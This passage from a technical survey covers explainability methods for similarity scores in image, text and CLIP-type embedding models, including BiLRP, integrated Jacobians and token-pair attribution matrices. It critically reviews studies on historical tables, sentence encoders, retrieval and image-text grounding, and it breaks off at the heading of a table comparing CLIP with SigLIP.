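The same problem appeared with book illustrations. VGG-16 gave high scores to two pairs of diagrams in which one diagram was a rotated version of the other. The lines showed that these scores came mainly from elements that looked the same after the rotation, at the centre of one diagram and the border of the other. Eberle and colleagues then changed the score to the maximum over all rotations and reflections of both images. BiLRP can still explain this score by explaining the combination that gave the maximum. The new lines connected some rotated content, such as the letters "tic" in one pair, but in the other pair a planet's triangular shadow still contributed little. Taking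 a maximum can also raise the scores of unrelated images, so the change needs testing on more than the two pairs that prompted it.

### The astronomical tables

In *Historical insights at scale*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2024) studied 9,793 pages of numerical tables from 359 editions of astronomy textbooks published between 1472 and 1650. They wanted to find pages that contain the same table in order to trace how mathematical knowledge spread. Labels for similarity are almost impossible to obtain for this collection, because checking every pair of pages by hand would take about 48 million comparisons and few experts can make them.

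The 2020 paper had already introduced an encoder for this purpose, the bigram network. Its first part, a small network, marks where each digit from 0 to 9 appears on the page. Eberle and colleagues trained it on a few hundred labelled digits and about as many patches without digits. The remaining layers are fixed. To find "25", these layers shift the map for "5" sideways and take the minimum of it and the map for "2" at each position, which is large only where a 2 stands next to a 5. They repeat this with several shifts to allow for different spacing, keep the maximum, and sum it over the page. The embedding has 100 coordinates, one for each pair of digits from 00 to 99.

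They compared this network with layer 17 of VGG-16 on one pair of pages with identical content. The bigram network matched equal digits, even at different positions on the two pages. VGG-16 did not distinguish between digits, and part of its score came from the borders of the tables. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities*, the preprint of the larger study, reports that the two encoders gave scores of comparable strength in a similar comparison, so the scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

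Eberle and colleagues conclude from a single pair that the bigram network is clearly superior for this task. The pair does show that VGG-16's score doesn't reflect only the numbers. It is weaker evidence about the bigram network, which counts digits by design, so the drawing mainly checks whether the digit detector worked on these two pages. One pair can't show how often the detector fails on faded print, or how often VGG-16 groups the wrong pages because it uses borders.

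The larger study is a better test, using 71 pages that historians had identified as tables of the Sun's position in the zodiac. The researchers used half of these pages as references and assigned each remaining page to the group of its nearest neighbour. Average purity of the resulting groups over ten random splits was 90% for counts of digit pairs, 78% for counts of single digits and 64% for VGG-16. This ranking matches the drawing, though this test used VGG-16's last convolutional block instead of layer 17.

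The drawings also helped with the historical research. The zodiac tables exist in two versions, one for the sixteenth century and one for the time of the ancient poets, when the Sun reached each position on a different date. The two versions have very similar digit counts because they contain nearly the same numbers in shifted columns. A BiLRP drawing limited to the digit pair "30" shows the shift. A drawing can show a single digit pair because the BiLRP matrix has one term per embedding coordinate, and each coordinate of this encoder, unlike those of VGG-16, has a clear meaning.

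### Encoders aligned with human judgements

BiLRP can also show what changes when someone modifies an encoder. BIFOLD describes a method that adjusts an encoder's embeddings with a linear map so that their similarities agree better with human judgements. This improved anomaly detection and learning from few examples, but only for models pretrained on billions of images. The researchers instead trained smaller models with a teacher model that had learned to imitate human judgements.

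A master's thesis from Aalto University, *Analyzing the effect of human alignment using Bilinear Layer-wise relevance propagation*, compares encoders such as ResNet-50 with and without an alignment layer. With the layer, the encoders tended to rely less on narrow cues such as local textures and more on the context. In one representative case, the relevance of the background rose by roughly 5–10%.

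For a linear alignment layer with matrix *A*, the explanation shows what such a layer can and can't do. If BiLRP leaves the weights of that layer unmodified, the new attribution matrix is

$$\sum_{k,k'}(A^\top A)_{kk'}\;\mathrm{LRP}(f_k,x)\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(f_{k'},x')$$

Alignment uses the original encoder's heatmaps, so it can't recover a detail that the encoder has discarded, and the comparison needs no new backward passes. It changes only how strongly the heatmaps combine, including combinations of different coordinates, which the original dot product leaves out.

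Whether more relevance on the background is an improvement depends on the application. People often judge two scenes similar because of their setting, so an encoder trained to match those judgments should use the setting too. Someone who wants to identify an animal regardless of its surroundings may prefer the original encoder.

### Which pairs to explain

How someone chose a pair limits what its explanation can show.

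| Pair | Useful for | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| An image with itself | Seeing which parts contribute most to the embedding | Every feature has a perfect partner |
| Two images of the same class | Checking an expected match | They may share a background as well as an object |
| A test image and its nearest training image | Seeing what search or nearest-neighbour classification relies on | The encoder chose the pair for its high score |
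| Two random images | Estimating how common a match is | Rare strategies seldom appear |
| Unrelated images with a high score, or related ones with a low score | Finding failures | The pairs are unusual by design |

A pair that shares only the suspected feature is also useful. For the historical tables, this would be two pages with the same borders but different numbers. If VGG-16 still gave them a high score, the borders or the layout would be the likely reason.

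One pair can refute a general claim. If someone claims that VGG-16's invariance on sports videos comes only from the athletes, the corner flag is a counterexample, provided that the explanation is faithful. Covering the flag in both frames and measuring the interaction is a quick way to check that. But the flag doesn't show how often static objects matter across the clips, and neither would ten more examples picked for being striking.

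Estimating a frequency requires a random sample and a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as a case. For example, a pair could count if more than a fifth of its positive relevance connects two background regions. If 12 of 60 random pairs meet the rule, the true share is probably between about 12% and 32%. If none do, the true share could still be as high as 5%. These ranges assume that the pairs are independent, so each photograph should appear in only one pair. The sample should also reflect the intended use. For a search system, the sample should pair random queries with their top results, because most random pairs of photographs would never appear together in a search.

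## Explaining sentence and retrieval similarity token by token

For two short sentences, an attribution matrix fits on a page as a table, with one sentence's tokens down the side and the other's along the top. It needs no lines between patches and hardly any thresholds. But tokens aren't always words, and some don't come from the text. How the encoder combines token vectors into one embedding also determines which cells can have a value.

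### From token vectors to a table of words

A tokenizer splits a text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer of BERT, a 2018 language model that many text encoders build on, keeps common words whole, splits rarer ones into pieces, and adds a marker at each end of the text. As before, the user sums the attributions over each token's coordinates to get one value per pair of tokens.

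The values for the pieces of a word can then be added or averaged. Suppose the pieces "key" and "board" have the values 0.10 and 0.06 with the word "typing" in the other text. Adding them gives "keyboard" a value of 0.16 and keeps the total of the matrix unchanged, so sums are better for explaining a single score. Averaging them gives 0.08. The matrix then no longer adds up to the score, but a word doesn't gain weight merely because the tokenizer split it, so averages are better for comparing kinds of words.

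The step that combines the token vectors is called pooling. Mean pooling averages them, so for texts with *n* and *n′* tokens and final vectors *h<sub>i</sub>* and *h′<sub>j</sub>* the dot product is

$$\Big\langle \frac1n\sum_i h_i,\ \frac1{n'}\sum_j h'_j\Big\rangle=\frac{1}{nn'}\sum_{i,j}h_i\cdot h'_j$$

The dot products between final vectors are therefore an exact attribution matrix for the last layer, and computing them requires no backward pass. Other encoders use the final vector of the start marker as the embedding. Their last-layer matrix has a single non-zero cell, for the pair of start markers, so only attribution to earlier layers can show how words contribute to the similarity.

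The markers always have their own rows and columns. Leaving them out makes the table tidier but can hide a large part of the score.

Möller and colleagues show a complete matrix for two sentences about coffee, one containing "not" and "good" and the other containing "bad". They use the adjusted S-MPNet encoder and attribute the score to layer nine, with a path of 500 steps. The similarity score is 0.82, and the cells add up to it with an error of about 0.001. The encoder matches "coffee" with "coffee", and it also relates "not" and "good" to "bad", so the high score doesn't come from the shared topic alone. Since the reference scores zero in this adjusted model, a cell can be read as a share of the score, and a value of 0.2 would be about a quarter of it. The division of credit between "not" and "good" is less certain at such a deep layer. Deleting "not" and recomputing the matrix would show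 whether "good" still matches "bad".

### Which words sentence encoders match

A list of the ten strongest matches is a poor account of an individual score. Möller and colleagues ranked the cells of each matrix by absolute value for 1,000 test pairs from the STS benchmark. The top 5% of cells added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, because large positive and negative cells often cancel. To bring it below 5 points, they had to include at least 78% of the cells, which is 176 of 225 for two sentences of 15 tokens each.

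They then averaged token values into words, labelled each word with its part of speech, and counted which part-of-speech combinations were most common among the strongest cells. S-MPNet relied mainly on nouns and verbs. Other encoders could give different results, since two encoders in their examples distributed the attributions differently even where their scores agreed.

Vasileiou and Eberle asked the same question with BiLRP, summing the relevance for each combination of word classes over all 1,379 test pairs of the benchmark. Two of their encoders are ordinary BERT with different pooling, and the third is SBERT, a BERT model trained on sentence similarity. The table gives the rank correlation between scores and human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the combinations with the most positive relevance.

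| Encoder | Correlation | Strongest combinations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, start marker | 20.3 | noun–noun, noun–verb, noun–end marker |
| BERT, mean pooling | 47.3 | end marker–end marker, noun–noun, noun–verb |
| SBERT, mean pooling | 84.7 | noun–noun, noun–end marker, noun–verb |

They conclude that a small, well-chosen set of combinations is enough to judge similarity quite well. The table gives a reason to doubt this, because the worst and best encoders have nearly the same profile. SBERT also gives considerable relevance to verb–verb and noun–adjective pairs, but the difference in quality must come mostly from which nouns it matches, which can't be seen from word classes.

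Summing relevance over pairs also favours common word classes, since a sentence with four nouns offers many noun pairs. When Vasileiou and Eberle took the mean relevance per pair instead, rare combinations ranked highest, such as "yes" with "yes" and "no" with "no" for SBERT. BERT with start-marker pooling reacted strongly to "nope" paired with a slash. The preference for nouns is therefore partly due to how common nouns are in English sentences.

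The match between the two texts' end markers is the clearest oddity. Every text has an end marker, so a match that contributed the same amount to every pair would raise all scores without changing the ranking. But the marker's vector depends on the rest of the text, so the match's contribution can vary. The match remained among the strongest combinations for BERT with mean pooling when the researchers used means, but it was much weaker in SBERT.

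Several kinds of evidence suggest that text similarity models don't take enough account of negation. The survey by Opitz and colleagues cites the 2024 follow-up by Möller, Nikolaev and Padó among the studies that point to this weakness. In another of these studies, Weller and colleagues had retrieval models rank documents that differed only by a negation, and most did no better than a random order. The coffee example shows that an encoder can handle a negation, but one example can't show how often this happens.

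All these encoders date from roughly 2018 to 2022, and current embedding models may not share their word-class profiles.

### Matching across languages

Vasileiou and Eberle also studied mBERT, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages, using machine translations of the STS benchmark. None of the encoders in this experiment was trained on similarity. Within English, German, Russian or Chinese, the correlation with human ratings was between 47.3 and 58.5. When one sentence was English and the other a translation, it fell to between 24.8 and 35.5.

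They compared the explanations for English and German to see why. In one pair with a human rating of 0.85, "eating" contributed to the English match, while its German counterpart "frisst" contributed less. The German match relied more on pairing "eine" with "eine" (the article "a"). Across the test set, noun–noun and verb–verb matches were weaker in the mixed setting than in English, and the article matches typical of German largely disappeared. mBERT thus seems to lose the matches it gets from identical words without gaining enough from matching words with their translations.

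Newer multilingual encoders do better at this, according to a study that accompanies a software package. Opitz, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Similar, but why?*, present XPLAINSIM, which offers three ways to explain text similarity:

- Its attribution module computes integrated Jacobians for unmodified encoders, including multilingual and retrieval models.
- A second module, "space shaping", retrains an encoder so that separate blocks of coordinates measure aspects the user has defined, such as named entities. Each block then has a similarity score of its own, at no extra cost when the encoder is in use.
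- The symbolic module doesn't use embeddings. It parses each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, called an Abstract Meaning Representation, and measures how much of the two graphs coincides.

To test the attributions, they used sentence pairs in English and ten other European languages in which people had marked corresponding words. The attribution matrices have a value for every pair of tokens, so two procedures were used to reduce them to links. One keeps a link only if each token is the other's strongest partner. The other treats the matrix as a transport problem, in which every token sends one unit of weight to the other sentence, favoring pairs with high attributions. Pairs that carry more than a threshold amount of weight become links. F1 combines precision, the share of links that are correct, with recall, the share of correct links that the procedure found.

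| Encoder | Mutual partners: precision | Mutual partners: recall | Mutual partners: F1 | Transport: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.527 | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.494 |
| Multilingual MPNet | 0.797 | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.606 |
| Multilingual MiniLM | 0.799 | 0.371 | 0.507 | 0.632 |
| Multilingual E5 | 0.775 | 0.477 | 0.591 | 0.638 |
| Multilingual GTE | 0.779 | 0.444 | 0.566 | 0.637 |

Linking words by position, first to first, second to second and so on, gives an F1 of 0.253. Such encoders are trained by comparing whole texts, without word-level labels, so precision near 0.8 is good evidence that they learn to match words with their translations. In one example, with a cosine of 0.82, the GTE encoder links "dog" to "Hund" and "kitten" to "Katze".

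The transport results are weaker evidence about the encoders. The procedure makes every token send its weight somewhere, even a token that hardly affects the score, so it may account for much of XLM-R's jump from 0.114 to 0.494. The study also does not compare transport with plain dot products between token vectors, which were a strong baseline in the noun-counting test. As with boxes in the pointing game, agreement with human links shows that a matrix is plausible but not that it is faithful. If an encoder matched articles with articles, a faithful explanation of it would have a low F1.

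### Biomedical sentences

Vasileiou and Eberle compared BERT and SBERT with the GPT-based SGPT on BIOSSES, a set of 100 pairs of biomedical sentences that five experts rated for similarity. All three models gave suitable scores to very similar pairs and made larger errors on dissimilar ones. To find out why, the researchers took the quarter of sentence pairs with the highest predicted similarity and the quarter with the lowest, and listed the five most relevant token pairs in each group.

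BERT and SBERT mostly matched a word with itself or a close variant, such as "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancers". In the low group they still matched related terms, such as "tumor" with "cancer". This works when two sentences make the same point, but two sentences about cancer can report opposite results. SGPT's list instead includes names of gene-regulating molecules, such as "miR-223" matched with "regulates". Vasileiou and Eberle suggest that SGPT is better at matching the vocabulary that matters for the task.

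The evidence for that suggestion is thin. SGPT's correlation with the experts was 69.6, compared with 66.7 for SBERT, a small gap for 100 pairs. Its top five token pairs also include "regulated" with "of", which is hard to read as specialist knowledge. Its explanations are also the least reliable of the three. In the test that rebuilds a sentence from its most relevant tokens, BiLRP's area on BIOSSES was only slightly below that of a random order for SGPT (22.28 against 23.67), while the gap was larger for BERT (7.55 against 9.63). Vasileiou and Eberle applied the special rule for the GELU activation to the BERT-type encoders but not to SGPT, so the odd pairs may come partly from the explanation method.

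### Search queries and stop words

Keyword search engines usually ignore stop words such as "the" and "of". Opitz, Michail and colleagues tested whether an embedding model learns to do the same, using a small encoder fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with relevant passages. For each query and its passage, they added up the attributions to each word of the passage. The sums for stop words were within 0.05 of zero in 97.6% of cases. The sums for content words ranged from −0.46 to 1.70, although many were also close to zero.

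They conclude that the model effectively ignores stop words. This is convincing for single words, but small values can add up. In a passage with 40 stop words, an average of 0.01 per word would add 0.4 to the similarity, which is a lot when a cosine can't exceed 1. The sum over all stop words in a passage would be a better test than the histogram of single values. Their stop word list, from the software library NLTK, also contains "no" and "not". If the encoder treats those like "the", then ignoring stop words, which looks sensible, would be a cause of the trouble with negation.

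Several retrieval studies use heatmaps that each cover one text. *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* replaces the query with padding while keeping the document intact, then does the reverse, to produce a heatmap for each. *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (2026) averages each query word's integrated-gradients value over the top documents and treats words with low or negative averages as candidates for clarification in a rewritten query. A heatmap is enough for this purpose because the goal is to find which query words help.

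In XPLAINSIM's remaining study, Opitz, Michail and colleagues examined how people distinguish similarity from relatedness. "Coffee" and "mug" are related, for example, but "coffee" and "tea" are more similar. They applied their symbolic module to STS, where people rated similarity, and SICK, where they rated relatedness. For each aspect of meaning, they kept only the pairs that differed in it and correlated the size of the difference with the human rating. Differences in negation and named entities predicted similarity ratings better than relatedness ratings. Similarity also depended more on who or what undergoes an action, and relatedness more on who performs it. However, the two datasets contain different kinds of sentences, which may explain some of the contrast. Whether a match between "coffee" and "mug" in a token table is an error may therefore depend on whether the application needs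 similarity or relatedness.

### Token matching that needs no attribution

Some systems avoid the problem by keeping a vector for each token and computing the score from matches between them. ColBERT, a retrieval model, compares every query token with every passage token, keeps the best match for each query token, and adds these up:

$$s(x,y)=\sum_{t\in x}\max_{u\in y}\ q_t\cdot c_u$$

where *q<sub>t</sub>* and *c<sub>u</sub>* are the vectors of a query token and a passage token. This is called late interaction, because the texts meet only after the encoder has processed each of them. BERTScore, which evaluates machine translation, computes the average best match in both directions and combines the two averages into an F1. In both cases the matches are the score, so a reader can see exactly what each one contributed.

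They explain only their own score, though. Take a query of two tokens and a passage of three, with these dot products:

| | low | cost | flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| flights | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Late interaction gives 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. Mean pooling gives the average of all six cells, 0.37. If the value for "cheap" and "cost" dropped from 0.5 to −0.5, the pooled score would fall to 0.2, while late interaction would stay at 1.5. Highlighting the best matches to explain a pooled score therefore leaves out cells that affect it, including every mismatch.

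Opitz and colleagues add that deep layers mix information across positions in late-interaction models too, so a match between two final vectors isn't necessarily a match between the two words at those positions. BiLRP and integrated Jacobians can attribute similarity to earlier layers, but they require much more computation.

*Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (Zhang, Kam and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge within one encoder, Qwen3-VL-Embedding. This model takes text, images and scanned documents, and uses the final vector of an end marker as its embedding. Training compares only these embeddings, but the other token vectors are also useful for matching. Late interaction over those vectors alone put the right image first for 61.2% of queries with the two-billion-parameter model, and for 15.6% with the generative model it was trained from.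 With the embedding model, comparing only the pooled embeddings gave 74.9%, and adding the two scores gave 75.3%.

They then built a harder test. Each query describes a report in which a certain code stands next to a certain coloured shape, and the wrong report contains the same codes and shapes in different pairings. Over 1,000 queries with two reports each, the pooled score chose correctly in 31.9% of cases and late interaction in 56.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Late interaction is only slightly better than chance, so the token vectors hold little usable information about the pairings. But the two scores must disagree on at least 24.9% of the queries, and in those cases a picture of the best token matches would explain a choice that the deployed system didn't make. These results are for text queries matched with images, and the gap may differ when both inputs are text.

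### Shortcuts in text embeddings

Pairwise explanations have shown some matches that have little to do with meaning. Vasileiou and Eberle found that in encoders without similarity training, much of the relevance goes to identical tokens, including articles and end markers. They also show pairs that mBERT scored too high, in which it matched merely related words, such as "train" with "waiting" and "clothing" with "shirt". Similarity training and a better choice of pooling reduced the matching of markers but did not eliminate it.

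The best evidence that word overlap causes errors comes from behavioural tests. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) used pairs of sentences with nearly the same words. Some pairs are paraphrases, and others differ in meaning because words have changed places, as in "the bank sued the tenant" and "the tenant sued the bank". Deng balanced the two groups so that the amount of overlap didn't show which pairs were paraphrases. The measure is the probability that a paraphrase pair scores higher than a non-paraphrase pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. Most of the 19 encoders reached 0.55 to 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. Late interaction over the token vectors of several language models gave 0.62 to 0.71, so keeping a separate vector for each token didn't solve the problem. When a language model read both sentences together, a simple classifier on its internal state reached 0.90 to 0.96.

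Unlike cosine similarity, the classifier had labelled examples to learn from. But a linear classifier trained on the same examples, using the two separate sentence vectors, stayed near chance. A small network that compared the separate token vectors reached 0.68 to 0.87 after training on 49,000 pairs. Like the test with codes and shapes, this suggests that token vectors contain some information that ordinary similarity scores don't use.

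Deng also simulated a help system that answers a question by finding the nearest of 2,222 stored entries. For 375 queries, the right entry had a twin with swapped words and a different meaning. Cosine similarity ranked the right entry first for 47% of those queries that were scored, compared with 86% in an ordinary collection of questions without such twins. The failure is severe, but how much it matters depends on how often a collection contains near-identical texts with different meanings.

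Revealing this takes two attribution matrices, one for a paraphrase and one for a sentence with the roles swapped. The matrix for the swapped sentence about the bank and the tenant would probably match "bank" with "bank" and "tenant" with "tenant", just as it would for a true paraphrase. But if the encoder registers the change of roles, the matrix for the swapped sentence should have lower or negative values for the words that moved.

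Embedding models may plausibly use shared names as a shortcut, but no pairwise study has yet established this. According to Opitz and colleagues, Nikolaev and Padó built sentences with controlled structures and found that sharing participants raises similarity more than sharing a verb. Two news reports about different events might therefore get a high score because both mention the same minister. A token-pair matrix could show how much of the score the name accounts for, and replacing the name in one report would test that attribution.

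Boilerplate, such as a legal notice at the end of every email, is also only a suspected cause of similarity. It would appear in the matrix as a block of strong cells between the two notices. The four-term expression can measure the match directly, as with the date stamps. If every document has the same notice, it may barely change the ranking for a short query, but in clustering, notices could group emails by the department that sent them.

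### Embedding models built on large language models

Many current text encoders start from language models with billions of parameters, but no published study appears to have computed a pairwise explanation for one of them. The nearest case is Vasileiou and Eberle's use of an SGPT encoder with 125 million parameters. Deng tested E5-Mistral-7B, which scored 0.61 on the English pairs, but did not attribute its behaviour to tokens.

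*Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) studies an embedding model that writes out its reasoning before embedding the query. It uses integrated gradients to find which of these reasoning tokens favour the correct result over a similar wrong one. Each token gets a single value, so the method doesn't show which part of the result that token matched. *Xetrieval* (2026) explains retrieval through sparse features, which are learned directions in the embedding space that people can describe in words. These features may suit long documents better than tokens do, since a 20-token query and a 5,000-token document form 100,000 token pairs.

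Computation is one obstacle. E5-Mistral-7B's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, so explaining one pair of texts would take 8,192 backward passes through seven billion parameters with BiLRP, or 409,600 with integrated Jacobians at 50 steps. Models like this one also contain layers that multiply two activations together, and the propagation rules for BERT don't cover those layers.

Analyzing a single phrase would take far less computation. The saving described for a single caption word also applies to BiLRP if all layers use unmodified weights and the special rules, because one forward-mode pass and one backward pass then give the phrase's whole row of the matrix. A good first phrase to test is the instruction that E5-Mistral-7B expects before each query, such as a request to retrieve relevant passages. This instruction is boilerplate, and its row would show whether it matches anything in the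 documents.

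## Explaining image-text similarity in CLIP-type models

A CLIP-type model compares a photograph with a caption, so its attribution matrix pairs image patches with words. This makes the matches easier to judge than matches between two photographs, because a reader knows which part of the picture a word refers to.

### Selecting a phrase or a region

CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder divides a photograph into 14 by 14 patches. For a caption of ten tokens, integrated Jacobians therefore give 14 × 14 × 10 = 1,960 values. Moeller and colleagues keep them in a three-dimensional table, or tensor, with two dimensions for the position in the image and one for the position in the caption. Let *A<sub>pt</sub>* be the value for patch *p* and token *t*. Selecting a phrase *T* gives a map on the image, and selecting a region *P* gives a map on the caption:

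$$\text{image map: } M_p=\sum_{t\in T}A_{pt}\qquad\qquad \text{caption map: } C_t=\sum_{p\in P}A_{pt}$$

Both maps come from the same tensor, so a user computes it once and can then try any number of selections.

Suppose the caption is "a man with a tennis racket" and the photograph shows a player on a court. Adding up the patches within each region, and leaving out the small words, might give these values:

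| | man | tennis | racket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Racket | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Court | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Selecting the court shows that it matches "tennis" and, somewhat less, "racket". Selecting the word "racket" gives 0.05 for the racket, 0.04 for the court and −0.02 for the player. Selecting "tennis racket" gives 0.07 for the racket and 0.10 for the court. The court is now the strongest region because "tennis" reasonably matches a tennis court, so a map should always include the exact words selected.

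Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues apply FIxLIP to a captioned photograph of an elephant with a bird that fits into one patch. The word "elephant" interacts positively with all the patches that show the elephant, and the bird's patch interacts mostly with "white" and "bird". "Elephant" also interacts with the word "small", since FIxLIP includes pairs of words within the caption. The individual value of "bird" is negative, so removing the word might raise the similarity score, although the encoder has matched it with the right patch.

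Some of the literature on CLIP uses "second-order" in another sense. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) studies how a single neuron in the image encoder affects the image's embedding through later layers. It finds that each neuron's effect is significant for less than 2% of images. These effects concern a single input rather than pairs of features.

### Why patch-text products mislead

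A simpler way to map a caption onto an image is to take each patch's final vector, apply the projection that CLIP uses for the whole image, and compute the cosine similarity between the projected vector and the text embedding. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, call the result an image-text similarity map (ITSM). Computing the map takes one forward pass and no derivatives. Moeller and colleagues tested a version that uses the vectors of individual caption tokens instead of the text embedding.

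However, CLIP's score doesn't depend on these patch vectors. In its vision transformers, an extra token called the class token collects information from the patches, and only its final vector becomes the image embedding. Replacing every patch's final vector with random numbers would leave the score unchanged, so an exact attribution to that layer would assign zero to every patch. Training compares only the pooled image and text embeddings, so it doesn't directly train a patch's final vector to match the words for what the patch shows.

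The maps tend to be reversed, with higher values on the background than on the object. Li and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 100% and subtracted the average over the background from the average over the object. Across three datasets, the mean difference was between −19 and −24 percentage points for all five CLIP encoders tested, two of them ResNets. Inverting the map for ViT-B/16 raised its overlap with the object's outline from 18% to 36%. The reversed maps explain why ranking patches by ITSM did far worse than chance in the deletion tests.

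Li and colleagues trace the reversal to pooling. They froze CLIP, trained new projections on three million image-text pairs with different ways of combining the patch vectors, and measured the same difference. It was −13.9 points with attention pooling, −4.1 with averaging and +16.7 with max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate. With averaging, the patch products do add up to the pooled score, apart from the scaling to length one, so the map correctly describes the last layer. The map still leans towards the background, which suggests that background patches hold information about the object by that layer.

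Two other papers locate the cause elsewhere in the network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in a follow-up titled *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, find that the last attention layer links patches to regions with a different meaning. They also find that the map for an empty text looks much like the noise in the maps for real labels, so part of each map is unrelated to the caption. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) examines the 576 patches of a larger encoder, ViT-L/14. It finds that patches on the object a text describes rank near the bottom in similarity to that text, and attributes this to the weak training signal those patches receive from the pooled embeddings. The two accounts are compatible, since the attention layers were trained with an objective that was never applied to individual patches.

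The reversal is regular enough to help select image patches. *AnchorPrune* (2026) speeds up LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, by keeping only some of CLIP's 576 patch vectors. Choosing them by negated instead of raw similarity raised one benchmark score from 80.2 to 85.8 with 64 vectors, and from 74.2 to 85.3 with 32. But *AnchorPrune* doesn't claim that CLIP's similarities are always inverted, and inverting a similarity map still doesn't make it an attribution of the image-text similarity score.

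### Which objects the models find

Moeller and colleagues call the link between a phrase and its region "grounding". They measure it by pointing-game energy, the share of a phrase's positive attribution that falls inside the object's box. The table gives the median percentage for six ViT-B/16 models before and after fine-tuning on the training split of the same dataset. Except for OpenAI's original CLIP, the models are named after their training data or the way it was selected.

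| Model | COCO, before | COCO, after | Flickr30k, before | Flickr30k, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72.3 | 78.0 | 64.4 | 73.4 |
| LAION | 49.4 | 71.1 | 38.2 | 54.6 |
| DFN | 46.5 | 71.4 | 35.4 | 53.1 |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2 | 57.5 | 37.0 | 49.2 |
| CommonPool | 43.0 | 57.7 | 36.7 | 44.6 |
| DataComp | 38.5 | 72.4 | 32.8 | 50.7 |

Fine-tuning took five epochs with CLIP's usual contrastive objective. Training used whole images and whole captions, without bounding boxes, yet the matches between words and image regions became much sharper. Moeller and colleagues infer that the original models generalise poorly beyond their training data and need to be trained explicitly on some kinds of object.

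The models may instead have mainly adapted to the style of the captions. People wrote the COCO captions to describe what is visible, whereas text from the web often names a place, a product or an event. A model can learn from a few epochs of such captions that nouns refer to things in the picture, without learning anything new about clocks or giraffes. Testing the COCO-tuned models on Flickr30k and the Flickr30k-tuned models on COCO would help distinguish the two explanations, but the published results cover each tuned model only on its own dataset.

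Grounding also varies widely between kinds of object. For the LAION model before fine-tuning, the average energy ranged from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards. Bears and elephants were near the top, and cell phones and baseball bats near the bottom. Some of this range arises because the measure is higher for large objects even when attribution is spread evenly over the picture. The energy would then equal the box's share of the area, which is large for an elephant and tiny for a phone. Dividing each energy by that share would make the classes easier to compare.

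Changes within a class don't have this problem, because fine-tuning doesn't change the boxes. Horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks improved most relative to the spread of the values. The original LAION model missed a clock in one example and gave a surfboard a negative value in another, but it found both after fine-tuning. These gains show that at least part of the earlier weakness came from the model and not from the size of the objects.

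### Objects that don't match

If a caption mentions a dog and a ball, pairing the word "dog" with the dog in the image might raise the similarity score, while pairing it with the ball might lower the score or have no effect. To test this, Moeller and colleagues took COCO images with at least two kinds of object, each appearing once, and summed the attributions between each object's words in the caption and each object's bounding box. The total for an object's own box was positive in 97.1% of cases. For the other object's box, it was negative in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after fine-tuning on COCO. They conclude that the models can penalise mismatches.

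The first figure is hard to explain unless the model matches words with objects. The second is weaker evidence, since random noise around zero would also be negative about half the time. It also lacks a comparison with ordinary background regions. If "dog" has negative values for two thirds of those too, the model isn't reacting to the ball in particular. The sign also depends on the reference inputs, so repeating the count with a grey image instead of the black one would show how many of the values stay negative.

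The hard-negative captions, which replace one object with a plausible but wrong one, also don't show whether a wrong object subtracts from the similarity score. The replacement usually lowered both the score and the value between the replaced word and the object's box, so the model tends to be sensitive to the wrong word. But the test counted a fall from a large positive value to a small positive one as a success, so the wrong word may only have added less. Applying the four-term expression to the wrong word and the object's region would settle this for a given pair.

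### Is the tennis court a shortcut?

Moeller and colleagues also looked at failures. For the LAION, OpenAI and DFN models, they collected objects from the COCO validation set with an energy below 0.2, about 200 image-caption pairs per model, and sorted them by hand into five groups:

- scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as baseball fields, bathrooms and offices;
- attributions that spill over the edge of the box;
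- objects that are partly hidden;
- objects that the model confuses with something else;
- difficult or unusual scenes.

The first group made up about half of the failures in all three models. In such scenes, a word often has positive values for objects it doesn't refer to. Moeller and colleagues suggest that the contrastive objective does too little to train the models to tell these objects apart, and propose adding training examples that separate them.

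One would expect this from CLIP's training objective, which requires the model to pick a photograph's own caption out of thousands. A tennis court is excellent evidence for a caption that mentions a racket, and distinguishing the racket from the court would help only if the same batch contained captions about courts without rackets, which are rare. The court is also legitimate evidence when someone searches a photo library for "tennis racket", since it will usually lead to the right pictures, but it is a shortcut when the same score is used to check whether a racket is present, and that check will fail on an empty court.

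The attributions alone don't show how often that failure occurs. Some of the low energies may come from the selected words. COCO's classes include "tennis racket" and "baseball bat", and when a caption uses the full name, "tennis" or "baseball" can correctly match the field, as in the table above. Other low energies may come from attributing to a hidden layer, where a patch of court may already hold information about the racket beside it. The model would then be using the racket, but the map would show it in the wrong place.

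Unusual scenes account for only a small share of the failures, but this is weak evidence against a heavy reliance on context. COCO has few scenes such as a racket in a kitchen, so the model had few chances to fail in this way. The analysis shows that the match between word and object is blurred in familiar settings. Calling this a Clever Hans strategy would also require evidence that the score for "racket" stays high after the racket is removed from the picture, in an application where that matters.

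### Comparing CLIP with SigLIP

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues used FIxLIP to compare CLIP with SigLIP and SigLIP-2, two later families of image-text encoders. They reused their pointing game on grids of four photographs, where an explanation scores higher if its interactions have the expected sign. The photographs came from ten ImageNet classes, with 50 images each. For the SigLIP models, they left out texts containing "goldfish" or "ipod" because those models' tokenizer splits each of these names into multiple tokens.

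| Size | Encoder | Text names 1 object | Text names 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
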